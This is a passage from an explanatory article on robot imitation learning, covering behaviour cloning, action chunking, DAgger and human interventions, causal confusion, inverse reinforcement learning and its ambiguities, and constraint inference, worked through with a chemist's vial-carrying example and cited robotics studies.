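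The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including IRL without further practice, unless the policy uses action chunks or diffusion. Behaviour cloning also avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, which is a good reason for the small disturbances recommended during recording. If the machine itself is unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues show that demonstrations alone can't prevent errors from growing exponentially, whatever the policy.

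Chunks slow the growth of errors because the policy reacts to its own deviations less often. Suppose a deviation carries over in full to the next step, and the policy's reaction can add an error of the same size. A policy that reacts at every step can then double the deviation each time, giving a factor of 2ᵀ over T steps. A policy that reacts once every k steps adds at most k errors per chunk, each no larger than the deviation at the start of the chunk. The deviation therefore grows by at most a factor of k + 1 per chunk, or (k + 1)ᵀᐟᵏ over the whole task. Over 100 steps, chunks of 50 reduce the worst-case factor from about 10³⁰ to 51² ≈ 2,600. Lazzati and colleagues prove bounds of this form, provided that the policy predicts the whole chunk well, and show that acting on older observations gives the same improvement. For stable machines, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection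 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that fairly short chunks can keep the error limited however long the task lasts.

These are worst cases, and policies can do much better on ordinary tasks. Foster and colleagues trained policies to make a simulated figure walk, a task with continuous actions. They scaled the total reward to be the same for every length of walk, and the policies' shortfall didn't grow with length.

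### Labelling the robot's own mistakes

If the trouble is that the policy ends up in situations the expert never recorded, the engineer can collect the expert's answers in those situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed a method for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
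4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, when the policy is poor, and fewer as it improves. With unlimited trips per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies will have an error rate, in the situations it encounters, close to the best that any single policy could achieve on all the data. The linear bound then applies if its condition about recovery holds. The guarantee is of little use if the network can't learn the expert's answers.

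Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, collecting the extra answers can't improve on well-trained behaviour cloning in the worst case. But they think the benefits seen in practice are probably real and that the theory is too coarse to explain them. For unstable machines with continuous actions, the result from Simchowitz and colleagues suggests that the original demonstrations aren't enough.

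DAgger is easiest to use when a program can supply the correct actions. Heydari Shahna and colleagues used it to refine the policy for their simulated 30-ton excavator. They started with 120,000 labelled examples and increased the total to 164,585 over three rounds of 96 trips each. A program calculated the correct joint speeds from the machine's geometry, even for failed trips. That calculation works for moving a bucket to a point in the air, but there is no equivalent formula for digging out a buried rock. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) return to the method for language-model agents, which can also fail at a long task because of one early mistake.

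Asking a person is much harder. At three seconds per answer, the chemist would need 50 minutes to label one 20-second trip with the vial, and would have to name motor commands while watching a robot that doesn't respond to them. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, warn that people in this position answer late and then overcorrect. Many of the answers are also wasted, because they cover situations a good policy would never get into. Most seriously, the robot has to get into dangerous situations before anyone can label them, while the person who knows how to escape has no control.

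### Learning from interventions

Intervening comes naturally to people who supervise machines. A method called HG-DAgger adds the parts of each trip that the person controlled to the training data. The person decides when to step in, so they don't have to answer sudden requests from the robot.

Spencer and colleagues' method also learns from the rest of the trip. If the person doesn't intervene, it treats the robot's actions as good enough. If the person does intervene, it treats the situation just before the intervention as bad and the person's actions as a good way out. The robot therefore learns both to avoid the edge of the track and to get back from it. In tests with a real and a simulated car, the policy learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, or about one minute, of human control.

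However, a chemist's failure to intervene is only weak evidence that the agent's commands were good. At 50 commands a second, a chemist who takes half a second to react will let 25 bad commands pass, and one who is looking at a phone will let them all pass. Discarding the last second of data before each intervention would deal with slow reactions but not with inattention.

Interventions also become rarer as the policy improves. If the robot errs on 9.5% of trips, the chemist would have to watch about 210 trips, or 70 minutes of carrying, to collect 20 interventions. That is far fewer than the 4,000 trips it would take to collect 20 near-spills of the chemist's own, and the interventions correct mistakes that this robot makes. But at an error rate of 1 in 100,000 commands, collecting another 20 would take about 2,000 trips, and few people could stay alert for that long.

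Taking over completely can be awkward when the robot is pressing on something, because letting go or pushing too hard may ruin the job. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies how to collect and use human corrections in real tasks of this kind. For the vial, the first rounds should use water, because the chemist can intervene to prevent a spill only if they see it coming.

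### Causal confusion

A policy can match nearly every recorded action while relying on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it. This problem is called causal confusion. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works only while the two stay together.

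A policy may be even more likely to rely on the robot's own previous command. Suppose the chemist changes speed four times during the 1,000 commands of a trip, for instance to slow down near a person. A policy that repeats the previous command will be right 996 times out of 1,000. It will be wrong the four times a decision was needed, and on its own it would never slow down. An engineer who looked only at the 99.6% match would miss this failure.

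de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found this problem in standard control tasks and in realistic driving. They showed that giving a policy more information can make it perform worse, because some of the extra information may be a misleading cue. Lazzati and colleagues likewise note that policies given a long history of observations usually do very badly, although they think the main reason is that such policies need far more data. This is another reason to record a step such as a label check as a single entry in the state, rather than giving the policy a long history.

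De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which cues matter by experiment, either by trying the policy in the environment or by asking the expert. DAgger and interventions can also help show which cues matter. When the robot fails to slow down, the chemist's correction adds a training example in which the previous command was "fast" and the right one is "slow".

Doing this automatically with camera images is difficult. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trains a policy while searching for the image features that matter to the task, and reports that this policy does better in new surroundings than an ordinary one. But its images produce 153,600 features, so the search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Moving the bowl between demonstrations is often an easier way to break the link. The engineer can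 also move it during testing to check that the robot still reaches for the cup.

### A compact policy for laboratory work

*Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (Suzuki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) shows how well behaviour cloning now works on real laboratory tasks. Its policy, TVF-DiT, controls a two-armed robot using images from three cameras and a written instruction. It combines two existing vision models, one good at shapes and the other at linking images to words, with two smaller networks that the team trained. One connects the instruction to the images, and the other is a flow policy that predicts 32 actions at a time. The system has fewer than 500 million parameters and runs on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, so a laboratory wouldn't need expensive computers.

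The team recorded 1,300 demonstrations by remote operation, which took about eight hours of recording, and trained the policy in about 18 hours on one desktop machine. They then tested it ten times on each task:

| Task | Replaying a recording | TVF-DiT, short instruction | TVF-DiT, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing a test tube with a brush | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Putting a scattered tube in a rack | 0 | 9 | 9 |
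| Spooning powder into a tube | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The difference between the last two columns comes from the wording used in training. The short instruction for scrubbing was "brush the tube", while the detailed one also mentioned the brush and which hand should hold each object. Suzuki and colleagues think the policy learned better when the instruction named every object involved. A policy trained on the detailed instructions still worked when given the short ones.

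Most failures happened during precise alignment. The brush missed the mouth of the tube or stopped scrubbing too soon, and tubes didn't quite line up with the rack. But the policy could correct some errors. When someone turned the tube in the gripper during a trial, the robot adjusted and resumed scrubbing.

Overall, the policy succeeded in 26 of 30 trials with detailed instructions. The demonstrations averaged about 22 seconds, or 1,100 commands at 50 a second. If errors were equally likely at every command and always fatal to the attempt, the policy would be making about one error in 7,700 commands, close to the rate assumed for the vial. Even an error rate this low per command can mean failing more than one attempt in eight. In fact, the errors cluster around insertion, so extra demonstrations of that part would probably help most.

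The team counted successes rather than safety violations. They judged by eye that the amount of powder transferred was stable in most trials, which would be too loose a standard for a toxic powder. With ten trials per task, even nine successes are compatible with a true success rate below 60%.

### Surgery with spoken corrections

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied imitation to a longer and more delicate job, the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal. In long procedures, failures compound across subtasks. If a procedure has 20 subtasks and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds only 82% of the time. If the robot notices and repairs nine in ten failures, this rises to 98%.

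Their system therefore has two policies. A high-level policy watches the operation and produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects one of the two. A low-level policy turns the selected instruction into movements. The training data contained ordinary demonstrations, with the flag off, and staged recoveries from errors such as a missed grasp, with the flag on.

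A surgeon can also speak the corrections. Periop Leader (2025) reports that the robot responded to commands such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". The team used verbal corrections to improve the high-level policy while the system was running, a version of DAgger that avoids much of the labelling work. The expert gives one phrase instead of hundreds of motor commands, and the low-level policy generates the movement. This works only if the low-level policy can carry out the phrase accurately and the expert has time to say it.

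The *SRT-H* project page reports that the team collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* puts the training video at 17 hours, which would make the average demonstration about three and a half seconds long. In the test, the robot completed the stage without human help on all eight gallbladders, none of which it had trained on. It corrected several of its own mistakes, including one where the clip applier reached for two tubes instead of one. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* adds that it handled a changed starting position and dye that made the tissue look bloody.

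Eight successes out of eight is impressive for a task this hard, but a system that fails one time in four would still succeed eight times in a row about 10% of the time. The organs were also outside a living body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The robot could retry a grasp several times without harming anyone, but even an immediate spoken correction from the surgeon can't undo a cut in the wrong place.

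## Inferring the reward behind the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to infer the reward behind the expert's actions. An engineer can then use that reward to train a policy for a new room or a different robot. Arora and Doshi note that even a slight change in the surroundings will likely make a learned policy unusable, whereas a learned reward may only need to be extended to cover new states.

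People can also check a reward before the robot moves. Suppose an IRL program estimates that the walkway penalty w is 6.2. The robot would then cross to save seven steps but not to save six, and the engineer can ask the chemist whether that is right. Nobody can check the millions of weights in a policy network this way. Much of this advantage disappears if the reward is a neural network too, as in many recent IRL programs.

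### Rewards that make the expert right

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first worked out which rewards would make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition, which has to hold for every action a that the expert didn't choose:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P₁ is the table of probabilities of moving between states when the expert acts, Pₐ is the same table for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the expert keeps acting from that state onward. The condition therefore means that the expert could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the usual policy.

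For a chemist who always takes the detour, this becomes 12 ≥ 16 − w, or w ≥ 4. Penalties of 5 and one billion both fit the recordings.

Ng and Russell chose among these rewards by linear programming. Their program maximises the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards, and caps the size of the rewards. For the vial, the margin is w − 4 and the penalty is λw, where the engineer chooses λ, so the program maximises (1 − λ)w − 4. If λ is below 1, w rises to the cap, and if λ is above 1, w falls to 4. The chemist's behaviour sets only the lower limit of 4, so w depends on the engineer's choice of λ and the cap.

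The condition also works poorly when demonstrations contain mistakes. If the chemist mistakenly crosses the walkway on one trip in ten, both routes can be optimal only if w is exactly 4.

### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng avoided the need to find the right reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of steps and the number of walkway crossings. A chemist who takes the detour nine times in ten averages 7.6 steps and 0.1 crossings per trip. Any policy with the same averages earns the same average reward as the chemist, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm looks for such a policy:

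1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, use RL to train the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose the first policy always crosses, averaging 4 steps and 1 crossing. The chemist takes more steps and crosses less, so the first guess at the weights rewards extra steps and penalises crossings. These weights describe the chemist's preferences poorly, but with only two routes available, the best policy under them is to take the detour every time. The chemist's averages now lie exactly between those of the two policies, so no weights make the chemist better than both, and the algorithm stops.

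The engineer can then mix the two policies so that the agent takes the detour on nine trips in ten and crosses on the tenth. The mixture matches the chemist perfectly, including the mistake. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a person could examine the policies and pick one, which is better here.

They calculate how many recorded trips are enough for the resulting policy to score within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ:

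m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features. With two features, γ = 0.9, a 95% chance of success and a tolerance of 1 point out of a possible 10, the answer is about 1,750 trips, though an easy task may need far fewer. The number of trips grows only slightly faster than the number of features, so including another feature that might matter adds relatively few trips.

### The maximum-entropy formula

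Many mixtures of policies can match the expert's averages, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture that is as random as possible while still matching them, so that it contains no preferences the recordings don't support. When actions have predictable results, this makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its return, or total reward:

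P(route) = e^(return) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(return) over all the possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the vial, the detour returns 12 and the walkway returns 16 − w, so the detour is e^(w − 4) times as likely. If nine of ten recorded trips take the detour, then

e^(w − 4) = 9, so w = 4 + ln 9 ≈ 6.2

A program finds this value by gradually correcting its predictions. With w at 0, the formula predicts that the chemist will cross on 98% of trips. The chemist crosses on only 10% of the recorded trips, so the program raises w until the prediction falls to 10%. With many features, it adjusts each weight according to the gap between that feature's average in the expert's demonstrations and its predicted average.

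Ten trips are too few to estimate w precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the chemist's true rate of detours corresponds to a w between about 4.2 and 10. Ninety detours in 100 trips would narrow this range to between 5.5 and 7.0. If the chemist never crosses, the estimate of w grows without limit, which in effect turns the penalty into a hard constraint.

A larger uncertainty comes from how consistently the chemist picks the better route. Let β stand for this consistency, so that the probability of a route is proportional to e^(β × return). The equation becomes β(w − 4) = ln 9, and each value of β gives a different penalty:

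| Assumed consistency | Inferred w | Predicted detours, 8-step detour | Predicted detours, 10-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (β = ½) | 8.4 | 90% | 77% |
| Standard (β = 1) | 6.2 | 90% | 55% |
| Twice (β = 2) | 5.1 | 90% | 14% |

All three rows predict the same behaviour in the original room, so no number of recordings there can distinguish an absent-minded chemist who cares a lot about the walkway from an attentive one who cares less.

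The chemist may have crossed the walkway only because they forgot to avoid it, but the formula treats that single crossing as evidence that the walkway isn't so bad. This can make the inferred penalty dangerously low. If one crossing in 1,000 ends in a spill, w = 6.2 implies a penalty of about 6,200 points per spill. A laboratory that accepted one spill in 10,000 crossings needed a penalty of 160,000 points per spill.

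The engineer also has to supply the right features, because IRL can find weights that the engineer couldn't choose, but only for features that the engineer listed. Suppose the engineer who forgot the walkway penalty also leaves crossings out of the features, but lets the program choose the points per step. The only remaining explanation for the detours is that the chemist likes walking, so the program infers a reward of 0.55 points per step, which makes four extra steps worth the required ln 9 points. An agent that optimised this reward would keep walking up and down with the vial until someone stopped it.

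The estimate of w also depends on the list of possible routes. If the room has two equally long detours, one around each end of the walkway, the formula gives each a share of the probability. The odds become 2e^(w − 4) = 9, and w drops to 5.5.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the formula on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS recordings of over 100,000 miles of driving. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips that the program hadn't trained on, its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a route chosen to minimise travel time. An alternative model, which applied the exponential formula to each turn instead of the whole route, did almost as well, at 77.7%. The learned weights were easy to inspect and, expressed in seconds, showed how much drivers disliked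 each kind of turn and road.

### Adversarial versions

Two routes are easy to add up, and Ziebart and colleagues could handle a road map with over 300,000 segments. Nobody can list every movement of a seven-jointed arm. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, explain how later methods estimate Z by sampling. One of them, guided cost learning, trains a policy on the current guess at the reward, records M trips and calculates

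Z ≈ average of e^(R(τ)) / q(τ)

R(τ) is the return of trip τ, and q(τ) is the probability that the policy would produce it. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the policy producing some trips more often than others.

Adversarial IRL turns this into a contest between two networks. A discriminator looks at behaviour and estimates the probability that it came from the expert rather than the policy:

D = e^R / (e^R + π)

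where π is the probability of that behaviour under the policy. Training adjusts R to make the discriminator more accurate, while RL adjusts the policy to make its behaviour pass for the expert's. When the policy matches the expert, D settles at ½ and R equals ln π. If each of the vial routes counts as one action, R is then ln 0.9 = −0.1 for the detour and ln 0.1 = −2.3 for the walkway. The difference is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, the same as between 12 and 16 − 6.2 = 9.8, so the contest arrives at the maximum-entropy answer by another route.

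Feature matching already contained this idea. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's choice of weights as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, after which RL searches for a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert.

A learned reward may recognise expert behaviour well but fail to guide an agent in places the expert didn't go. Szot and colleagues gave maximum-entropy methods four recorded paths to a goal in the centre of a square. The learned reward was high close to those paths and gave almost no direction elsewhere, although a useful reward would rise towards the goal from every side. Their method changes the reward so that a policy trained on it copies the expert's actions more closely. Because that policy explores during training, the reward has to be useful away from the recorded paths too. On harder tests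 with new starting points or goals, its success rate was more than twice that of the other inverse reinforcement learning methods.

### What remains ambiguous

Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly what can be learned about the reward from unlimited recordings of an expert in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the expert follows the exponential rule with a known β, two kinds of ambiguity remain. The first is potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards along the way without changing how policies rank. The second is any change to the rewards for particular outcomes that keeps each action's average reward the same. If β is unknown, the overall scale of the reward is also unknown.

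None of this matters while the robot stays in the same room, because every remaining reward ranks the policies there in the same order. A perfectly consistent expert reveals less, because the recordings then show which policy is best but generally not how the others compare.

The ambiguity becomes a problem when the surroundings change. Suppose a robot that crosses the walkway meets somebody on one crossing in 100, and the recordings show only that the average penalty for a crossing is 6.2 points. The chemist may dislike all crossings equally, or may dislike only meeting people, with a penalty of 620 points each time. On a busier walkway, where the robot meets somebody on one crossing in 20, the average penalty is still 6.2 under the first reward but 31 under the second. At night, with one meeting in 1,000 crossings, the average penalty under the second reward is only 0.6, so the robot should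 cross.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the chances of each outcome change even slightly, some reward that fits the recordings will lead to the wrong policy. For example, a reward could subtract 1,000,000 points for meeting somebody and add 10,094.75 points for an empty crossing. At one meeting in 100 crossings, this also averages out to a loss of about 6.2 points per crossing. If meetings become 1% rarer, the average becomes a gain of about 95 points. The proof allows rewards like this, but no chemist has such preferences, so the result is mainly a warning against letting a program choose from all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate prove the same for a change in the discount factor.

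### Wrong assumptions about the expert

IRL also needs a rule for how people turn what they want into actions, and every such rule is at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in this rule are harmless. If the exponential rule has the wrong β, the learned reward comes out too large or too small but still ranks every policy correctly. With the vial, doubling β and halving every reward would leave the chemist's predicted choices unchanged. The differences between the values of w in the table are more serious because arrival is fixed at 20 points and a step at 1, so the whole error goes into w.

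They prove that a wrong β is the only error the exponential rule can tolerate if the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to identify the best policy, the rule tolerates any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This is reassuring for the original room, where every penalty in the table favours the detour. A rule that assumes a perfect expert tolerates no error.

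In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that a small error in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This holds for any rule in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the exponential one. With w at 4.01, the chemist would take the detour on 50.25% of trips, and with w at 3.99, on 49.75%. Even 10,000 recordings could easily be too few to distinguish these rates, yet the robot would go round under the first reward and across under the second. The wrong choice would lose the chemist only 0.01 points a trip, but Skalse and Abate count the error as large because their measure ignores the overall size of the reward.

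Other errors have larger effects. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu's *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines the time horizon, which is how far ahead the program assumes the expert plans. If the program assumes only four steps, the walkway route reaches the destination in that time and scores 16 − w, while the detour does not and scores −4. To explain nine detours in ten, w would have to be 20 + ln 9 ≈ 22.2.

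A program can also be wrong about which options the expert had. If somebody had blocked the walkway during five of the nine detours, the chemist would have made only five choices, four of them for the detour, and w would be 4 + ln 4 ≈ 5.4. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

The same recordings can't determine both the rule and the reward. Setting β = −1, which describes a chemist who usually picks the worse route by mistake, gives w = 4 − ln 9 ≈ 1.8. These values fit nine detours in ten just as well, but a robot that optimised the resulting reward would always cross. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations of reward and rule are also simple.

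These results rule out guarantees, but they don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Skalse and Abate also say that a reward used only to help a robot imitate doesn't have to match the expert's true preferences. An engineer who wants to read off w and reuse it in another laboratory does need a reward that matches them.

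### Several layouts, prior knowledge and questions

The last column of the table suggests that the most practical answer is to record the chemist in a second room, where the detour takes 10 steps. The three accounts of the chemist predict detours on 77%, 55% and 14% of trips there. A few recordings can therefore separate what the chemist values from how consistently the chemist acts on those values, provided that the chemist is equally consistent in both rooms.

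Bayesian IRL handles this by giving every candidate reward a probability and updating it as recordings arrive. If the three rows start out equally likely, recordings from the original room leave them equally likely. If the chemist then takes the 10-step detour on five trips out of ten, the probability of w = 6.2 rises to 82%, with 16% for 8.4 and 2% for 5.1. These probabilities also show the engineer how much doubt remains, and can be used to bound how badly the robot might perform. In a third room where the detour takes seven extra steps, for example, the most likely reward favours crossing, but there is a 16% chance that this is wrong. The robot could take the detour or ask. The method is hard to scale because the number of possible rewards grows very quickly with the size of the task.

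How much the program can learn from demonstrations depends on the room's layout. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. Demonstrations in one grid are enough to infer a reward that works in both, while even unlimited feedback in the other cannot rule out rewards that fail in the first. Similarly, the program would learn nothing about w in a room with no way around the walkway, because the chemist would have no choice to make.

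Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the program decide where to collect the next demonstration. It first tries each available environment to get a reliable estimate, then picks the ones that should reduce its uncertainty most. They prove how many demonstrations are enough for the reward to transfer, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. Their experiments needed significantly fewer demonstrations. The result is consistent with the impossibility proof, which assumes that all the demonstrations come from one environment.

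The engineer can use prior knowledge to rule out absurd rewards without more recordings, such as by requiring that crossings never earn points or that a penalty depends only on where the robot is. Szot and colleagues used a reward that depends only on the state because earlier work found that such rewards generalise better. A restriction like this does harm if it also excludes the true reward, for example when the chemist cares about who is on the walkway.

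A hand-written reward is useful evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), treat it as an observation about what the designer wanted in the environment the designer had in mind. If the engineer wrote the vial reward for a room with no walkway, the lack of a penalty for crossing one gives no information about how bad crossing would be. A robot that plans cautiously under this uncertainty would avoid the walkway, even without a demonstration.

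The engineer can also ask the chemist, "Would you still go round if it took 10 steps?" One answer may be as informative as many recordings, although people don't always do what they say they would.

### Reinforcement learning inside the loop

Most IRL methods train a policy to test each guess at the reward. Feature matching does this in step 4, and guided cost learning and adversarial IRL do it to get their samples. IRL therefore removes the need to write the reward, but it usually still requires a simulator or another safe way to explore. Early guesses can be strange, as when feature matching began by rewarding long walks, so training on them in a real laboratory would be unsafe.

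Repeating the training is also slow. Molaei and colleagues needed about 17 hours to train their rock-lifting policy on one reward. At that rate, ten rounds of feature matching, each starting from scratch, would take about a week. Newer methods change the reward after only a few policy updates and keep training the same policy, so the total time can be closer to that of a single long run.

Some methods need little or no trial and error. With a complete model of the environment, a program can plan instead, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their road map. The vial calculation needed only a list of routes. When there is no model, the program can estimate one from the demonstrations. The Gradient describes an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng that works in this way:

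1. Record the expert and estimate how the machine responds to each command.
2. Find the best policy for the estimated model.
3. Try it on the real machine.
4. If it does much worse than the expert, add the new data to the model and repeat.

The machine never explores at random, since each attempt runs the best policy the program has found. But the attempts still take place on the real machine, and a policy may exploit an error in the model the first time it runs.

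*Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, covers the case where the program has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot experiment or question the expert. Their approach estimates the set of all rewards that could explain the behaviour, so that somebody who may know more about the task can choose one later. An engineer can also look for conclusions that hold for every reward in the set, such as that the robot should take the 8-step detour.

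### Helicopters and lunar excavators

The helicopter work of Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng remains the classic demonstration of IRL on a real machine. A pilot flying a roll trades off position, angle, speed and smoothness without being able to put numbers on the trade-offs. Random exploration would almost certainly have crashed the helicopter on the first trial, according to The Gradient. The conditions favoured IRL because the pilot was highly skilled, engineers could measure what the pilot was trading off, and a crash would have harmed mainly the helicopter.

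More recently, Kim and Ham (2025) compared IRL directly with behaviour cloning in *Human-Inspired Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Excavator Operations in Lunar Environments*. They simulated an excavator on the Moon that had to swing its bucket to a dump area past a rock, a truck and a moving rover. People demonstrated the task with a joystick in 40 random layouts, and Kim and Ham tested the agents in 30 others.

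They divided the job into avoiding obstacles and reaching the dump area. For each part, the program learned a weight and a discount factor from the demonstrations by Bayesian IRL, which makes only four numbers in all. The agent scores its possible movements using the distance to each object and the time until a collision, which it estimates by simulating a short way ahead. A success meant reaching the dump area without a collision:

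| Agent | Success in 30 new layouts | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | 73% | 15.7 m |
| Behaviour cloning | 30% | 18.0 m |

The gap in success is too large to be luck, but it doesn't all come from learning a reward. The IRL agent was given the distances and a way to look ahead, and had only four numbers to learn. The copying agent was a neural network that had to learn to avoid a moving rover from 40 recordings, and it might have done much better with the same look-ahead. The result does show that when an engineer can describe a task with a few good features, very few demonstrations are enough to weight them.

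The agent's choice of route is more worrying. The human experts were asked for the safest, most efficient path, and they consistently took the safest and longest way around the obstacles. The IRL agent often went around the other side because it was shorter. Kim and Ham count this as an advantage because it saved time, but the agent may have learned too low a weight for safety, much as a low estimate of w would send the vial robot across the walkway. On a site with people, an engineer should find out why the experts took the longer route before accepting the shorter one.

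The two failures that Kim and Ham illustrate were harmless. The agent lowered the boom as far as it would go, got no closer to the dump area and ran out of time. The features described the obstacles well but didn't fully capture the excavator's physical limits.

### Why most robots copy actions instead

Behaviour cloning is far more common than IRL in current robot systems. Suzuki and colleagues' laboratory robot, the surgical robot and π₀.₅ all learned mainly by copying recorded actions. Kim and Ham write that researchers have not yet widely explored IRL in construction robotics.

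Engineers probably choose behaviour cloning over IRL mainly because it is more convenient. It takes one training run, needs no simulator and works directly from camera images. It can also start from a model already trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots. IRL needs either good features or a neural network reward that nobody can interpret, then a second stage of training to turn the reward into a policy. Engineers who want a reward so that a robot can improve through practice can now often get one from a vision-language model or from a person pressing a button.

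IRL has an important advantage when the robot can practise safely. Szot and colleagues note that it avoids the compounding errors of policies that copy the expert, because the agent experiences the results of its own mistakes during training. It also suits tasks where demonstrations are scarce, layouts change often and a few measurable features describe what the expert cares about.

A robot can use different methods for different parts of a job. Suzuki and colleagues' demonstrations of handling tubes contain hundreds of small adjustments that would be very hard to explain with a short reward, and copying works well for these movements. Choosing a route across a laboratory involves a few quantities that a chemist could discuss. The vial robot could therefore copy how the chemist grips and tilts the vial, and plan its route with a learned penalty that the chemist has checked.

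## Inferring what the expert avoids

A robot with a learned penalty will still cross the walkway if crossing saves enough steps. The chemist may instead follow a rule against taking an open vial onto the walkway, however many steps that would save. Constraint inference tries to recover rules like this from demonstrations. The engineer supplies a reward for the main goal, and a program searches for actions that would have earned the expert more reward but that the expert never took.

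The engineer's original vial reward, with 20 points for arriving and 1 off for each step, can be used here unchanged. It describes the goal fairly well and leaves out only what is forbidden. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most rewards combine a goal with things to avoid, and that the goal is often easy to write. They illustrate this with two bridges. In the real world, a lion is on the shorter one, but the simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the shorter bridge. An expert who takes the longer bridge shows that something is wrong with the shorter one, though not what.

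### Finding the most likely ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy formula, which makes the probability of a route proportional to e^(return). A ban removes some routes, and the remaining ones share the probability. Under a set of bans C, the probability of N recorded trips is

P(recordings | C) = e^(return of trip 1) × … × e^(return of trip N) / Z(C)ᴺ

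Z(C) is the sum of e^(return) over the routes that C allows. If C forbids anything in the recordings, their probability is 0. The numerator doesn't depend on C, so the most likely bans are the ones that make Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding anything the expert did. These bans rule out the routes the expert would otherwise most probably have taken.

Suppose the chemist takes the detour on all ten trips. With w = 0 and no ban, the walkway scores 16 and the detour 12, so the chance of a detour on any one trip is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8%. The chance of ten in a row is about 4 in 10¹⁸. With a ban on crossing, the detour is the only route left, so the chance of ten in a row is 1.

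A real task has far too many combinations of possible bans to try them all, so Scobee and Sastry add one at a time:

1. Predict how the expert would behave, given the reward and the bans so far.
2. For each candidate, calculate the share of predicted trips that would include it at least once. A candidate can be a place, an action or a feature such as "on the walkway".
3. Discard any candidate that occurs in the recordings, and ban the one with the largest share.
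4. Repeat until another ban would barely improve the match between the predictions and the recordings.

Without the last step, the program would eventually ban everything missing from the recordings. Adding bans one at a time may not find the best set, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the program's bans rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

One test of the method used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program had already learned a reward from people crossing the empty floor, and it used the new recordings to infer where the obstacle was. It found the obstacle but didn't ban every square of it, because a few bans were enough to explain the detours. It also banned three squares that were free. A robot approaching the obstacle from another side could enter the squares the program missed. For the vial, a single feature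 covering the whole walkway would avoid this problem.

The method can't tolerate a mistake in the recordings. If the chemist crosses once in ten trips, a strict ban on crossing gives the recordings a probability of 0. If no other ban fits, the program chooses the model with no bans, even though that model gives the recordings a probability of only about 2 in 10¹⁶. The engineer should ask the chemist about the crossing before running the program. If it was a mistake, the engineer can reasonably remove the recording. If the chemist had looked both ways and decided it was safe, a strict ban is the wrong model of the rule.

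### Training a network to recognise forbidden actions

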